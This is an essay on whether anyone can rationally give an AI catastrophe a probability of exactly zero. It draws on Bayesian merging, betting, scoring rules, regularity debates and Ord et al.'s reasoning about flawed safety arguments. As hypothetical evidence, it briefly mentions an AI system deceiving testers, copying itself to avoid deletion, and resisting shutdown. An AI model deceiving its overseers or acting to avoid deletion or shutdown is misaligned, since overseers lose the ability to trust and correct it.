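*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition about zeros is essentially necessary for merging. If Anna gives an AI catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, Ben gives it 5%, and they agree about everything else, evidence can change only Ben's probability. Provided the evidence eventually settles the question, Anna is certain that Ben will come to agree with her. Ben thinks there is a 95% chance of that and a 5% chance that they will never agree, however strong the evidence becomes.

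The condition is also a poor measure of how far apart two people are. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, observe that credences of 0 and 0.000001 in the same event violate it, while credences of 0.01 and 0.99 can satisfy it. For most purposes, the first pair agree and the second pair don't. Nielsen and Stewart also deny that rationality requires two people to assign zero to the same events, since it is unclear whose zeros everyone else should adopt.

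The theorem is also limited to what the two observers expect. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) says that, on the theorem's Bayesian interpretation, the result "only concerns a Bayesian's beliefs". If both observers had given the actual world probability zero, the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

It also sets no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon ran 80 more simulations with the same sceptic and optimist, drawing the coins' rates of heads from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 tosses, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event still averaged 0.30. Agreement was slowest for coins that landed heads less than once in 250 tosses, because the optimist had started with almost no credence in such coins. A tiny credence only delays agreement, but people may not have enough time to reach it.

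In the short run, shared evidence can even move people's estimates further apart. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, two polling experts consider an election in which each of two parties has two possible candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. Then both learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party nominated its weaker candidate, so his estimate falls to 33%. The second thinks it nominated the stronger one, so his rises to 67%. Neither expert made a mistake or started with a zero. News that a company had caught its AI system deceiving testers could divide people in the same way, since one person may take it as a sign that such systems deceive and another as a sign that testers catch them.

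So avoiding zeros makes long-run agreement possible, but that agreement may come too late to be useful. This matters more for AI than for coins, because everyone might be dead by the time the evidence settles whether AI causes human extinction.

### Bets

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated a credence as a price. If your credence in rain is 0.3, you regard 30p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and you will buy or sell at that price. He proved that prices that break the laws of probability expose you to a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. He called prices without this defect coherent.

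An exact zero can pass de Finetti's test. Suppose you give away a ticket that pays £1 if some possible event occurs. You aren't certain to lose, because the event may not occur, but you could lose £1 and can't gain anything. In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny proposed a stricter standard that rules this out. According to Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, Shimony called it coherence and Kemeny called it strict fairness, but strict coherence is the name that lasted. Prices are strictly coherent if every combination of bets that could lose could also win.

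Shimony and Kemeny showed that, when there are finitely many events, strict coherence is equivalent to obeying the laws of probability and giving every possible event a probability above zero. Philosophers call the second requirement regularity. The original result applied to someone who prices every event in the system, which nobody does. Flaminio and colleagues extended it to a person who prices only some of them. Such a person is strictly coherent if and only if some regular probability agrees with their prices.

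The argument therefore has two premises: that a person with a credence of zero should be ready to give the ticket away, and that it is irrational to be ready to make a bet that can lose but never win. De Finetti was not persuaded that coherence needed strengthening. A critic could also deny the first premise. On a credence of zero the ticket is worth exactly nothing, so keeping it is as good as giving it away, and a cautious person could keep it to break the tie. A defender of the argument can reply that she would happily give away a ticket that paid out if 7 were even. If she hesitates to give away a ticket on AI catastrophe, the hesitation suggests a small positive credence.

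What counts as a bet that *could* lose also matters. Tang notes in *Regularity Reformulated* that Shimony meant a loss that logic allows, while the philosopher Robert Stalnaker stated regularity in terms of what is compatible with a person's knowledge. Someone who claims to know that AI won't end the world by 2030 would break Shimony's rule but not Stalnaker's. Tang objects that Stalnaker's version is too permissive, since it would allow complete certainty about any ordinary fact a person knows, such as that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. But Tang also argues that the betting argument doesn't support Shimony's version either, and that at most a modified argument supports a different one.

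A more obvious difficulty is that if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to present the ticket or pay. A person who gives away tickets on human extinction can never lose money by doing so, so the argument doesn't seem to apply to her.

The usual reply is that the bets only illustrate an attitude. Joyce notes that some philosophers think incoherent credences are faulty because they involve inconsistent value judgments, not because they lead to self-defeating choices. *Dutch-Book Arguments* (1996) compares coherence with logical consistency, which is a standard for beliefs whether or not anyone makes money from them. On this view, a person who assigns an exact zero is at fault because she values a ticket that could win a prize no more than a blank piece of paper. She makes that judgment while she is alive, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone will ever honour the ticket. Lindley's urn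 likewise separated the probability of an event from the value of a prize.

A bet on extinction can also be arranged so that the sceptic pays first. Suppose he lends a worried friend £1,000 at the ordinary rate of interest, and the friend agrees to repay it on 1 January 2031 if people are still around. If they are, the sceptic gets what any other safe loan would have paid him. If they aren't, the friend has spent the money and the sceptic has gone without it for the last years of his life. Compared with making a safe loan, he can only lose, but if he gives extinction a probability of exactly zero, he has no reason to ask for extra interest.

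### Scores

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Two common ones are the logarithmic rule and the Brier rule. The logarithmic penalty, measured in units called nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

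| Forecast | Logarithmic penalty if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 0.001 nats | 0.998 | 0.000001 |

If the event happens, a forecast of 0 scores infinitely worse than a forecast of one in a thousand under the logarithmic rule, and the forecaster's average stays infinitely bad however good their other forecasts are. Under the Brier rule, the two forecasts score almost equally badly. The penalty for an exact zero therefore depends on which rule a forecasting contest's organisers choose, and the argument from scores is only as strong as the case for the logarithmic rule.

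There is a case for the logarithmic rule when events are rare. Forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million are very different opinions about a disaster. If the disaster happens, the logarithmic rule gives them penalties of 6.9 and 13.8 nats, while the Brier rule gives them almost the same penalty, 0.998 and 0.999998. But the logarithmic rule gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens, which is harsh when the "0" was a typing error or meant "less than half a per cent". An organiser can avoid this by refusing forecasts below, say, 0.1%, but then nobody can report a smaller probability even if it is correct.

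Both rules are what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they really think. Someone who sincerely holds an exact zero sees no chance of incurring the infinite penalty, so 0 is their best forecast under either rule, and the argument gives them no reason to change it.

The scoring argument has more force against rounding. Suppose your real credence is 0.001 and you report 0. Your expected penalty rises from 0.008 nats to infinity under the logarithmic rule, but only from 0.000999 to 0.001 under the Brier rule. That increase of 0.000001 gives you little reason to report 0.001 instead.

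Scoring has a further weakness for forecasts of human extinction. Somebody has to be alive to work out the score, so a forecast of zero gets a perfect score under both rules whenever anyone can check it. A person who says "0%" every year will always have a better record on that question than a person who says "1%", even if 1% was right all along.

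## Whether a possible event can rationally have probability zero

If some possible event should have a probability of exactly zero, Cromwell's rule has exceptions, and an AI catastrophe might be one of them. Philosophers have argued about such events when debating regularity, the requirement, familiar from strict coherence, that every possible proposition have a probability above zero.

### What counts as possible

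Shimony's and Stalnaker's versions of regularity differ over what counts as possible, and the philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, considers other kinds of possibility. Shimony's choice, logical possibility, makes regularity too demanding. Formal logic doesn't rule out that Clinton is the number 17, but a person can rationally give that idea zero credence.

Suppose instead that "possible" covers every way the world could have been. The world could have contained no thinking beings, so everyone would have to give some credence to the hypothesis that it contains none, even though considering the hypothesis refutes it. This exception doesn't help a forecaster, who can be certain that thinkers exist today without being certain that any will exist in 2031.

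In the version Hájek finds most plausible, an event is possible for a person if they have not ruled it out. Like Stalnaker's version, this is much weaker than Lindley's rule. It lets someone who has completely ruled out an AI catastrophe keep a credence of zero, however bad their reasons. To refute it, a critic would need an event that a person regards as possible but still rightly gives a probability of zero.

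Hájek thinks people can also break regularity by giving a live possibility no probability at all. Some philosophers hold that a person making a free choice can't assign a probability to what she will choose, though onlookers can. On that view, the head of an AI company might have no credence about whether she will release a dangerous system, but the rest of us could still have one.

### Darts, coins and physical constants

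Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, discusses a dart whose exact centre is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. If the board is a metre square, the chance of landing in a central strip is 1/100 when the strip is one centimetre wide and 1/1,000 when it is one millimetre wide. The vertical line down the exact middle lies inside every such strip, however narrow, so the probability of hitting it must be smaller than every positive real number, which leaves only 0. Yet the dart can hit the line, because it has to land on some vertical line and the middle one is no harder to hit than any other.

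An endless run of heads raises the same problem. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row and about a 1 in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row. An endless run must be less probable than any finite one, but it is just as possible as any other endless sequence of heads and tails.

Real darts have blunt tips and nobody can toss a coin for ever, so Easwaran adds another example, the exact value of a physical constant. Experiments narrow the value to a range, which a physicist can divide into a thousand or a million intervals that seem equally likely to contain it. The credence in any one exact value must then be at most one in a thousand, at most one in a million, and so on as the intervals get smaller.

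Lindley's rule already allowed some possible events to have probability zero, since for continuous quantities it requires only a probability density above zero everywhere. Every interval, however short, then has a positive probability, while each exact point has a probability of 0.

The zeros cause trouble elsewhere in the theory, as Hájek shows. The probability that the dart hit the line, given that it hit the line, is surely 1, but the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. A free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart hits the line has an expected value of zero, so under the standard theory it is no better than no ticket, although it could make you rich and can't cost you anything. Hájek would take the ticket, and he concludes that orthodox Bayesian theory needs repair. He would start by treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi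 did, instead of calculating them as ratios.

Easwaran uses this repair to answer the argument from learning. Suppose you learn that the dart hit either the middle line or another particular line ten centimetres to its left. You had given both this evidence and the middle line a probability of 0, but your credence in the middle line can now reasonably be one half. So a credence of zero has to stay at zero only when the new evidence had a probability above zero.

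### Infinitesimal probabilities

Defenders of regularity have tried to avoid these zeros by extending the number system. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed how to add infinitesimals to the real numbers without contradiction. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The enlarged system, known as the hyperreals, obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so half an infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal. In 1980 the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed giving infinitesimal probabilities to events such as the dart hitting the middle line.

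Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2007 that infinitesimals can't give an endless run of heads a probability above zero. In Easwaran's retelling, someone tosses two fair coins, each once a second forever, starting the second coin one second after the first. Let A be the event that the first coin always lands heads, B the event that the second coin always lands heads, and C the event that the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.

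1. A and B are both endless runs of heads from a fair coin, and the starting time shouldn't matter. So P(A) = P(B).
2. B and C concern tosses that happen at exactly the same moments. So P(B) = P(C).
3. For A to happen, the first coin must land heads on its first toss, which has a probability of ½, and then C must happen. These are independent, so P(A) = ½ × P(C).
4. Putting the three together, P(A) = ½ × P(A). Only 0 is equal to half of itself, so P(A) = 0.

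The last step is ordinary arithmetic, so it rules out an infinitesimal just as it rules out one in a million.

Critics have attacked the appeals to symmetry in the first two steps. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argued that with infinitesimals it is a basic property of "shifts", which move a whole sequence of tosses along by one place, that fails, rather than regularity. Ruth Weintraub had also defended the view that B is more probable than A, treating a run that starts a second later as having one toss fewer. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument*, claimed that the argument was "refuted prior to publication". Easwaran agrees with Williamson that all three probabilities are 0, but he thinks our intuitions show only that neither B nor C is more probable than the other, not that they are equally probable. A defender of regularity can escape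 Williamson's argument, but only by denying at least one of the two symmetries.

Two other arguments don't depend on those symmetries. In the first, Hájek describes "a kind of arms race" between defenders of regularity and their critics. If the defenders use the hyperreals as probabilities, a critic can imagine a dart that lands on a hyperreal number between 0 and 1. Each point lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width, so its probability must be smaller than every positive infinitesimal, which again leaves only 0. The defenders can then add smaller numbers, and the critic can add more points. The second argument is a theorem by Alexander Pruss. Within the usual kind of probability theory, regularity fails whenever the set of outcomes is larger than the set of available probabilities, so the critic can always defeat it by choosing a large enough set of outcomes.

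In his own argument, which is about people, Easwaran assumes that a person's credences depend on physical facts that real numbers can fully describe. If those credences were hyperreal, there would have to be a rule that turns real numbers into hyperreal ones. Standard set theory can prove that such rules exist only by using the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them. Easwaran thinks it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is so complicated. His argument applies only to Robinson's hyperreals, and he does not present it as a final refutation of regularity.

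It hardly matters to the dispute about AI who is right, because ordinary evidence cannot raise either a zero or an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary positive probability. Infinitesimal odds multiplied by a trillion are still infinitesimal. Someone who gave an AI catastrophe an infinitesimal probability would comply with the letter of Cromwell's rule, but a lifetime of alarming test results would not raise that probability to one in a million.

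### Evidence that might be mistaken

Ordinary Bayesian updating produces probabilities of one and zero. When you look outside and learn that the pavement is wet, your credence that it is wet becomes 1 and your credence that it is dry becomes 0. Lindley's rule permits this because it exempts whatever a person takes as given. But if you mistook moonlight on dry pavement for water, later updating by Bayes' theorem can't lower your credence that the pavement was wet below 1.

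The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way of updating in which nothing has to become certain. An earlier philosopher, C. I. Lewis, had held that "If anything is to be probable then something must be certain." Jeffrey replied that it is probabilities all the way down. His rule takes a new credence in the evidence, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and averages over the two cases:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

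In the wet pavement example, you start with a credence of 0.2 that it rained in the night. That credence would be 0.69 given a wet pavement and about 0.03 given a dry one. You glance out in poor light and become 80% confident that the pavement is wet, so your new credence in rain is 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.2, or about 0.56. A better look then makes you only 30% confident that it is wet, so your credence in rain falls to 0.69 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.7, or about 0.23. If the first glance had made you 100% confident that the pavement was wet, the better look could not have lowered that confidence.

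The rule does not explain where the 80% comes from, and E. T. Jaynes dismissed it as an "ad hockery". The rule also cannot raise a credence that starts at zero. If your credence in rain is 0 whether the pavement is wet or dry, any weighted average of the two is also 0.

### Doubting a proof

Lindley exempted logically true and logically false statements from his rule. The exemption is harmless for an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence at once, but people have to work the consequences out. Someone who had divided 2,021 by every prime up to 41 and always found a remainder would reasonably be fairly confident that it is prime. In fact it equals 43 × 47. The claim that 2,021 is prime was therefore logically false all along, but it would have been odd to give it a credence of 0 before anyone tried 43.

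Some doubt can remain even after a proof, because you may have made a mistake in it. If you make a mistake in one out of every 200 long calculations, your credence in the result of the next one should be nearer 99.5% than 100%, even if the calculation is purely a matter of logic.

The usual laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so a person with such doubts seems to break them. Easwaran avoids this by letting a person's set of possibilities include some that are in fact contradictory. For someone who hasn't yet tried dividing by 43, "2,021 is prime" is still a possibility. On this approach, Cromwell's advice can cover mathematics too, at least for people who make mistakes. Arbital quotes Rafal Smigrodski's remark "I am not totally sure I have to be always unsure," which applies the same doubt to the advice itself.

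### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of an AI catastrophe, went further in the essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He proposed leaving 0 and 1 out of the probabilities, as mathematicians leave infinity out of the integers. His main argument is that 0 and 1 become minus and plus infinity on the log-odds scale. He also points out that a die might not show a number from 1 to 6, because it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it.

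Critics replied that probability theory requires both 0 and 1. If a coin can't land heads and tails on the same toss, the probability of "heads and tails" is 0. The probability of "rain or no rain" is 1, and the separate probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to it. Yudkowsky conceded that theorists would have to rederive many theorems. He also conceded that a symbol for "all possibilities I haven't considered" would restore the missing total, but he found such a symbol inelegant and hoped to do without it.

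The die example shows only that people leave possibilities off their lists. Adding "anything else" to the list brings its total probability back to 1. The argument from log-odds is no stronger, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity for any quantity, and quantities such as the number of apples in a box can still be zero. The sound version of Yudkowsky's claim is that the mathematics should keep 0 and 1, but people shouldn't assign either as a credence to a claim about the world. This is Lindley's rule, and Yudkowsky's unease about certainty adds to it only if that unease extends to logic.

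### Models that statisticians throw away

Working statisticians routinely give zero probability to things they know are possible. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe a study of income and voting in the United States that Gelman had worked on. His team's first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Fitted to survey data, it showed that richer people within a state were more likely to vote Republican. The model gave zero probability to this effect varying between states, and no amount of survey data could have raised that probability within the model.

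The team found the fault when they plotted the model's curves against the survey averages in each state and the curves didn't fit. They switched to a model in which the effect could vary, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they tried to make similar plots after the 2008 election, the second model failed too, so they expanded it again.

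Statisticians call the general method a posterior predictive check. They use the fitted model to simulate many datasets, then check whether the real data resemble them. If the real data would be very unlikely under the model, they have reason to reject it, even without a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi compare this with physics around 1900, when Newton's theory clearly had serious problems but physicists did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

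The blog post *Non-Bayesianism for Bayesians* uses urns to illustrate the problem. In a simplified version, urns A, B and C each hold 99 balls marked with the urn's own letter and one ball marked Z. There is also a one-in-a-million chance that somebody has brought in a fourth urn, full of Z balls. You leave this possibility out of your model to save work. Someone then draws five balls from a single urn, putting each one back, and all five are marked Z. Your model still gives A, B and C one chance in three each. If you had included the fourth urn at one in a million, you would now be 99.99% sure of it. Checking your model against the draws would also have alerted you, because the model gave five Z balls in a row a probability of one in ten billion.

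Some readers of the post objected that leaving out the fourth urn was simply a blunder, and that a sensible person would have included "something else" as a hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that this is enough. To update the probability of "something else", you need to know how probable the data would be if it were true, and it is hard to say what an unspecified hypothesis predicts. Even if you could calculate that, including the hypothesis could greatly change your other results.

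A person who says there is zero chance of an AI catastrophe could defend the claim in the same way. Their zero is part of a picture of the world, perhaps one in which AI is a tool that people control. If AI systems began to behave in ways that didn't fit this picture, the person would abandon both the picture and the zero, even though updating by Bayes' theorem could not have raised the probability above zero.

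This defence is reasonable, but it implies that zero is not the person's real credence. Gelman and Shalizi remark that most statisticians don't believe their models are true, so their credence that the truth lies anywhere within them is "not 1 but 0". Likewise, someone ready to discard a picture of AI must think it might be wrong. If a catastrophe could happen in that case, their overall credence in one is above zero, and "0%" is only its probability under that picture.

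The defence also gives up some of the appeal of Bayesian reasoning. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, argue that nobody can anticipate all the ways in which future models will fail, so no single set of starting probabilities could cover the whole process of breaking and replacing them. They admit that this conflicts with logical consistency, one of the usual reasons for being a Bayesian, but accept the conflict because a model is "a tool for learning, not a suicide pact". But Bayes' theorem doesn't determine what replaces a discarded model, so a person who abandoned a zero could go to one in a million or to one in two.

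Finally, the defence works only if the person actually checks the picture against evidence. A picture in which no catastrophe ever happens will fit the news until one does. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs to draw predictions from it that can be tested sooner, such as that AI systems won't resist being switched off, and to decide what result would count against it.

### Which exceptions fit an AI catastrophe

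An AI catastrophe, unlike a dart hitting a line, could happen in many ways and at any time over many years. The claim that it will begin at one exact instant, specified to infinitely many decimal places, may deserve probability zero for the same reason as the claim that the dart will hit the middle line. But "before 2030" and "some time in the 2030s" are intervals, and the dart argument gives no reason to assign zero to an interval. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, observes that endless coin tosses and perfectly continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice. He thinks some other zero-probability problems do, but that ordinary probability theory can handle them by keeping "enough" regularity.

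Easwaran's point about learning doesn't help either, because it lets a person move from a probability of zero only through evidence to which they had also given zero. Even a firm sceptic would give some positive probability to encountering evidence that might bear on AI, such as reading next year about a system that copies itself to avoid deletion. This evidence therefore differs from the exact position of a dart, and it leaves a prior of zero at zero.

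No one can have observed that an AI catastrophe won't happen, because it would be in the future. The exemption for logic would require a proof that such a catastrophe is a contradiction, and Marc Andreessen's "category error" claim is far from a proof. Even someone who had one should allow for a mistake in it, as they would with a long sum.

The remaining defence is practical. It is available to anyone who uses "no catastrophe" as a working assumption and can say what would make them drop it, and equally to someone who assumes that doom is certain. In both cases the person's actual credence lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the assumption doesn't show where.

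## How close to zero a confident denial can go

A sceptic who accepts that the probability of an AI catastrophe is above zero could still put it at one in a billion. That complies with Cromwell's rule, but very few arguments are reliable enough to support a number that small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain why in *Probing the Improbable*.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a team of engineers studies a possible catastrophe and calculates its probability as one in a billion. They have calculated how likely the catastrophe is if their own argument is sound. A reader has to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

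P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the engineers' argument looks very solid, so you give it only one chance in 1,000 of being flawed. You also think a catastrophe is unlikely even if they have made a mistake, and you put that probability at one in 1,000 as well. The sum is:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The probability of catastrophe should be about one in a million, a thousand times the engineers' figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the engineers made a mistake. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that they had made a mistake rather than that their estimate was correct.

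The result barely changes if the engineers conclude that the catastrophe is impossible. P(X | A) is then 0, but P(X) is still one in a million.

Doubt about the argument raises a very small probability, even though the engineers could have overestimated the danger. A figure of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, but it can rise almost to 1. For a calculated risk of 10%, an error could easily go in either direction, and a one-in-a-million correction would make no practical difference.

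A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have one chance in 1,000 of being flawed will both be flawed one time in a million. If the risk is still one in 1,000 when both are flawed, the possibility of flawed arguments adds one in a billion to the total risk, down from one in a million with a single argument. Two arguments that share an assumption help less, because an error in that assumption can invalidate both.

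Ord and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the engineers' figure at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million still brings the average to about one in 10 million, a hundred times what the engineers calculated.

### How often experts make mistakes

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. The American physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a sound theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a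 Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

To estimate how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

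Ord and colleagues also considered mistakes in simple arithmetic. Studies of hospitals found dosing errors in about 1–2% of the drugs staff gave, even though a patient's life could depend on the dose. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, so Ord and colleagues guessed a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. This figure is rough, because they found no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, but the true rate would have to be many thousands of times lower to justify a claim of one in a billion in the engineers' example.

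Most arguments about AI catastrophe contain few calculations that anybody could check in this way. They depend on judgments about the goals and abilities of future systems and how people will respond. Assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in such an argument would be generous, whether it concludes that we are safe or doomed.

### Particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000. Some people feared that it would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might turn the whole Earth into more of itself. In 1999, analysts noted that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

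The analysts' calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk the analysts had calculated.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such collisions are safe, because even if they often destroyed planets, all observers would live on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed the mistake for years, but correcting it supported their conclusion that the collider was safe and gave an even lower limit on the risk.

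When the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, the main fear was of black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each of which would matter only if the ones before it failed:

- Any black holes would decay almost at once.
- Even if they didn't decay, they would be a special danger only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely.
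- Even if they lasted and lost their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but Mangano put the risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of any argument, however good, and the chance that the physics is wrong must be vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

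Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the collider would have to be if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it (the probability of disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill). With about 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster had to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety case had one chance in 10,000 of being seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument that would justify such a low figure and said that the existing safety report should not settle the question.

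The philosopher Robert Crease rejects this style of reasoning. In *Unknown unknowns* (Crease, 2016), he complained that people who raise unknown dangers as a reason to close colliders are "doing a disservice to science". His complaint is fair if the only evidence of danger is that physicists sometimes make mistakes, because an error in a paper about black holes doesn't make black holes any more likely to destroy the Earth. The important number is the probability of disaster that somebody would estimate if they knew the rest of physics but had never read the paper. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate.

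### How often people are wrong when they feel sure

A person's feeling of certainty is another possible reason to trust a very small probability. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested such feelings in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). They asked people to choose the likelier answer to general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. In some versions, participants said which of two causes of death killed more Americans and gave the odds that they were right.

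When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that their answers were right, they were right only 81–88% of the time. At a million to one, they were right 90–96% of the time, which means they made four to ten mistakes in every hundred answers. Well-calibrated people, whose stated probabilities match how often they are right, would have made about one mistake in a million such answers. Many participants were willing to bet money on the odds they had given.

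Trivia questions can exaggerate overconfidence, because researchers may choose ones with surprising answers. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 1991 that average overconfidence disappeared when they picked questions at random from a natural set, such as questions about which of two German cities has more people. But that result is about average confidence and gives no reason to trust someone who claims to be right 999,999 times in a million.

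The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions about real events from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. About 15% of the events that they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" didn't. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) adds that it made no difference how long the experts had worked in their field or whether they had access to secret information.

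Tetlock's results show that an expert's "impossible", on its own, can't support a probability of one in a million. They don't show that 15% of all the disasters experts call impossible will happen, because Tetlock also asked about political questions that seemed open at the time, such as whether a country's borders would change. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses his data, warns that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

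It is hard to learn from experience how to judge probabilities as small as one in a million. Someone who made ten predictions a day, each with that chance of being wrong, would wait about 274 years on average for the first mistake. No personal track record could establish this much reliability, so anyone who claims it needs to explain where it comes from.

Many experts have also wrongly said that something could not be done. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the method he had in mind, firing particles at atoms one at a time, which used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction in which the neutrons released by one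 reaction set off more reactions. A team led by Enrico Fermi produced a chain reaction in Chicago nine years after the speech.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that when you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He thought that no text explained this. ChatGPT came out that November and could correctly say that the object moves. LeCun's example was a poor guide to what text could teach a machine, though he could reply that a correct answer is not the same as understanding.

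People remember these remarks because they turned out to be wrong, and rarely talk about the physicists who correctly said that perpetual motion is impossible. So the anecdotes don't show how often such claims fail, but they do show how an expert can get one wrong. Rutherford and LeCun both knew their subjects extremely well, and each ruled out a result after considering only the ways of reaching it that he could think of. Someone who says that AI could never cause a catastrophe can easily make the same mistake.

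### When a tiny probability is reasonable

People make correct judgments about tiny probabilities every day. In a lottery with 45 million tickets and one winner, your ticket has a one in 45 million chance of winning. The possibility that someone rigged the draw barely changes that chance unless you have a reason to think it is rigged in your favour. You also couldn't give every ticket a one in 1,000 chance to be on the safe side, because the probabilities of all the tickets have to add up to 1.

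A lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning because it is one of 45 million equally likely tickets. No one has a similar list of equally likely futures in which only one contains an AI catastrophe. The comparison works better for a very specific story, such as one in which a particular AI system kills everyone with a particular virus in March 2029. That story could deserve a tiny probability even if AI catastrophe as a whole doesn't, just as each ticket is very unlikely to win although some ticket will.

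A more general reply to the argument about flawed arguments is that the risk may be minuscule even if the argument for safety is wrong. In that case, allowing for a flaw adds little to the estimated risk. The table holds the engineers' estimate at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000, and varies only how high the risk would be if there were a flaw.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
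|---|---|
| One in 10 | About one in 10,000 |
| One in 1,000 | About one in a million |
| One in a million | About two in a billion |
| One in a billion | One in a billion |

The bottom row applies to dropping a pencil. You can't prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. Ord and colleagues use this example to explain why their argument doesn't rule out every action.

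Where AI belongs in the table depends on how plausible a catastrophe is if your main reason for doubting it is wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that AI will always be a tool that people control. She thinks that if she is wrong, people will probably notice and fix the problem, so she puts the risk of catastrophe in that case at one in 1,000. The 5% chance that she is wrong then adds one in 20,000, or 0.005%, to her total estimate. That is below LeCun's limit of 0.01%, so his figure doesn't require superhuman confidence in any one argument.

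One in a billion is much harder to defend. If the sceptic is still 95% sure that AI will remain a tool, the risk if she is wrong has to be below one in 50 million. She would need to be almost certain that people could control an AI that had already turned out not to be a controllable tool. Grady Booch's comparison with the oxygen in his room implies a probability so small that no argument about AI could support it.

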